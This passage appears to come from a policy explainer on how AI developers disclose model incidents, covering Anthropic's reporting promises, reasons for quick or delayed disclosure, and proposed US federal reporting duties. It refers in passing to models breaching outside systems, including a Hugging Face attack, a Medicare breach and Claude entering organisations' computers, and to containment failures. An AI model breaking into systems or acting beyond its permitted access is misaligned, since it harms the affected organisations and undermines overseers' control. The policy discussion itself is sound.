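On September 9, Anthropic promised to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour, in addition to what it reports when it releases a model. It said it would have clear criteria for what it reports and when, but the announcement did not include them. Until Anthropic publishes these criteria, outsiders cannot check whether it has left out a case it should have reported.

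### Reasons for speed and reasons for delay

Fast disclosure prompts others to search their own records, as Anthropic and then Irregular did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach 43 days before the public heard of it. A similar delay in disclosing the Hugging Face attack would have kept it from the public until early September, and hacking tests might have continued all summer in environments that nobody knew were online.

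Protecting victims is a good reason to withhold some details. Anthropic held back most of its incident transcripts in July because they could expose the organisations that Claude had entered. Publishing a flaw before its owner can fix it would also help other attackers. In the Medicare case, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. These reasons for delaying publication do not justify a delay in telling the victim, who cannot fix a flaw without knowing about it.

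Incomplete facts are a harder problem. Anthropic attributes its overconfident July explanation partly to its wish to disclose quickly. The early post still described the main events, and Anthropic had warned that it might revise the account. A developer can reduce this risk by first publishing what a model did and explaining why only after more work.

Companies also cite commercial secrets, as Anthropic did over METR's November findings. This reason applies more to training methods than to the fact that a model entered somebody's computer. Anthropic removed one incident from its August risk report. When the company asked Mythos 5 to review the draft, the model wrote that the incident was among the most informative about alignment and that Anthropic could have published a version without the sensitive details, according to The Next Web. A Claude model is not an independent reviewer, but the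 suggestion is sensible because readers would learn from even a short description that an incident exists.

### Proposals for a federal duty

No US federal law requires developers to report such incidents. The Indian Express reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called this "a big problem" and said reporting of incidents and containment failures should be mandatory. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill that would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

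After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar informally asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission has confirmed that it received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when, so it is unclear whether OpenAI filed it before the Reuters story. EU law may not have required the report, since a company may also report as a precaution.

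OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Ryan promised hearings if Democrats won the House in November's elections. Democrats won and will take control in January 2027.
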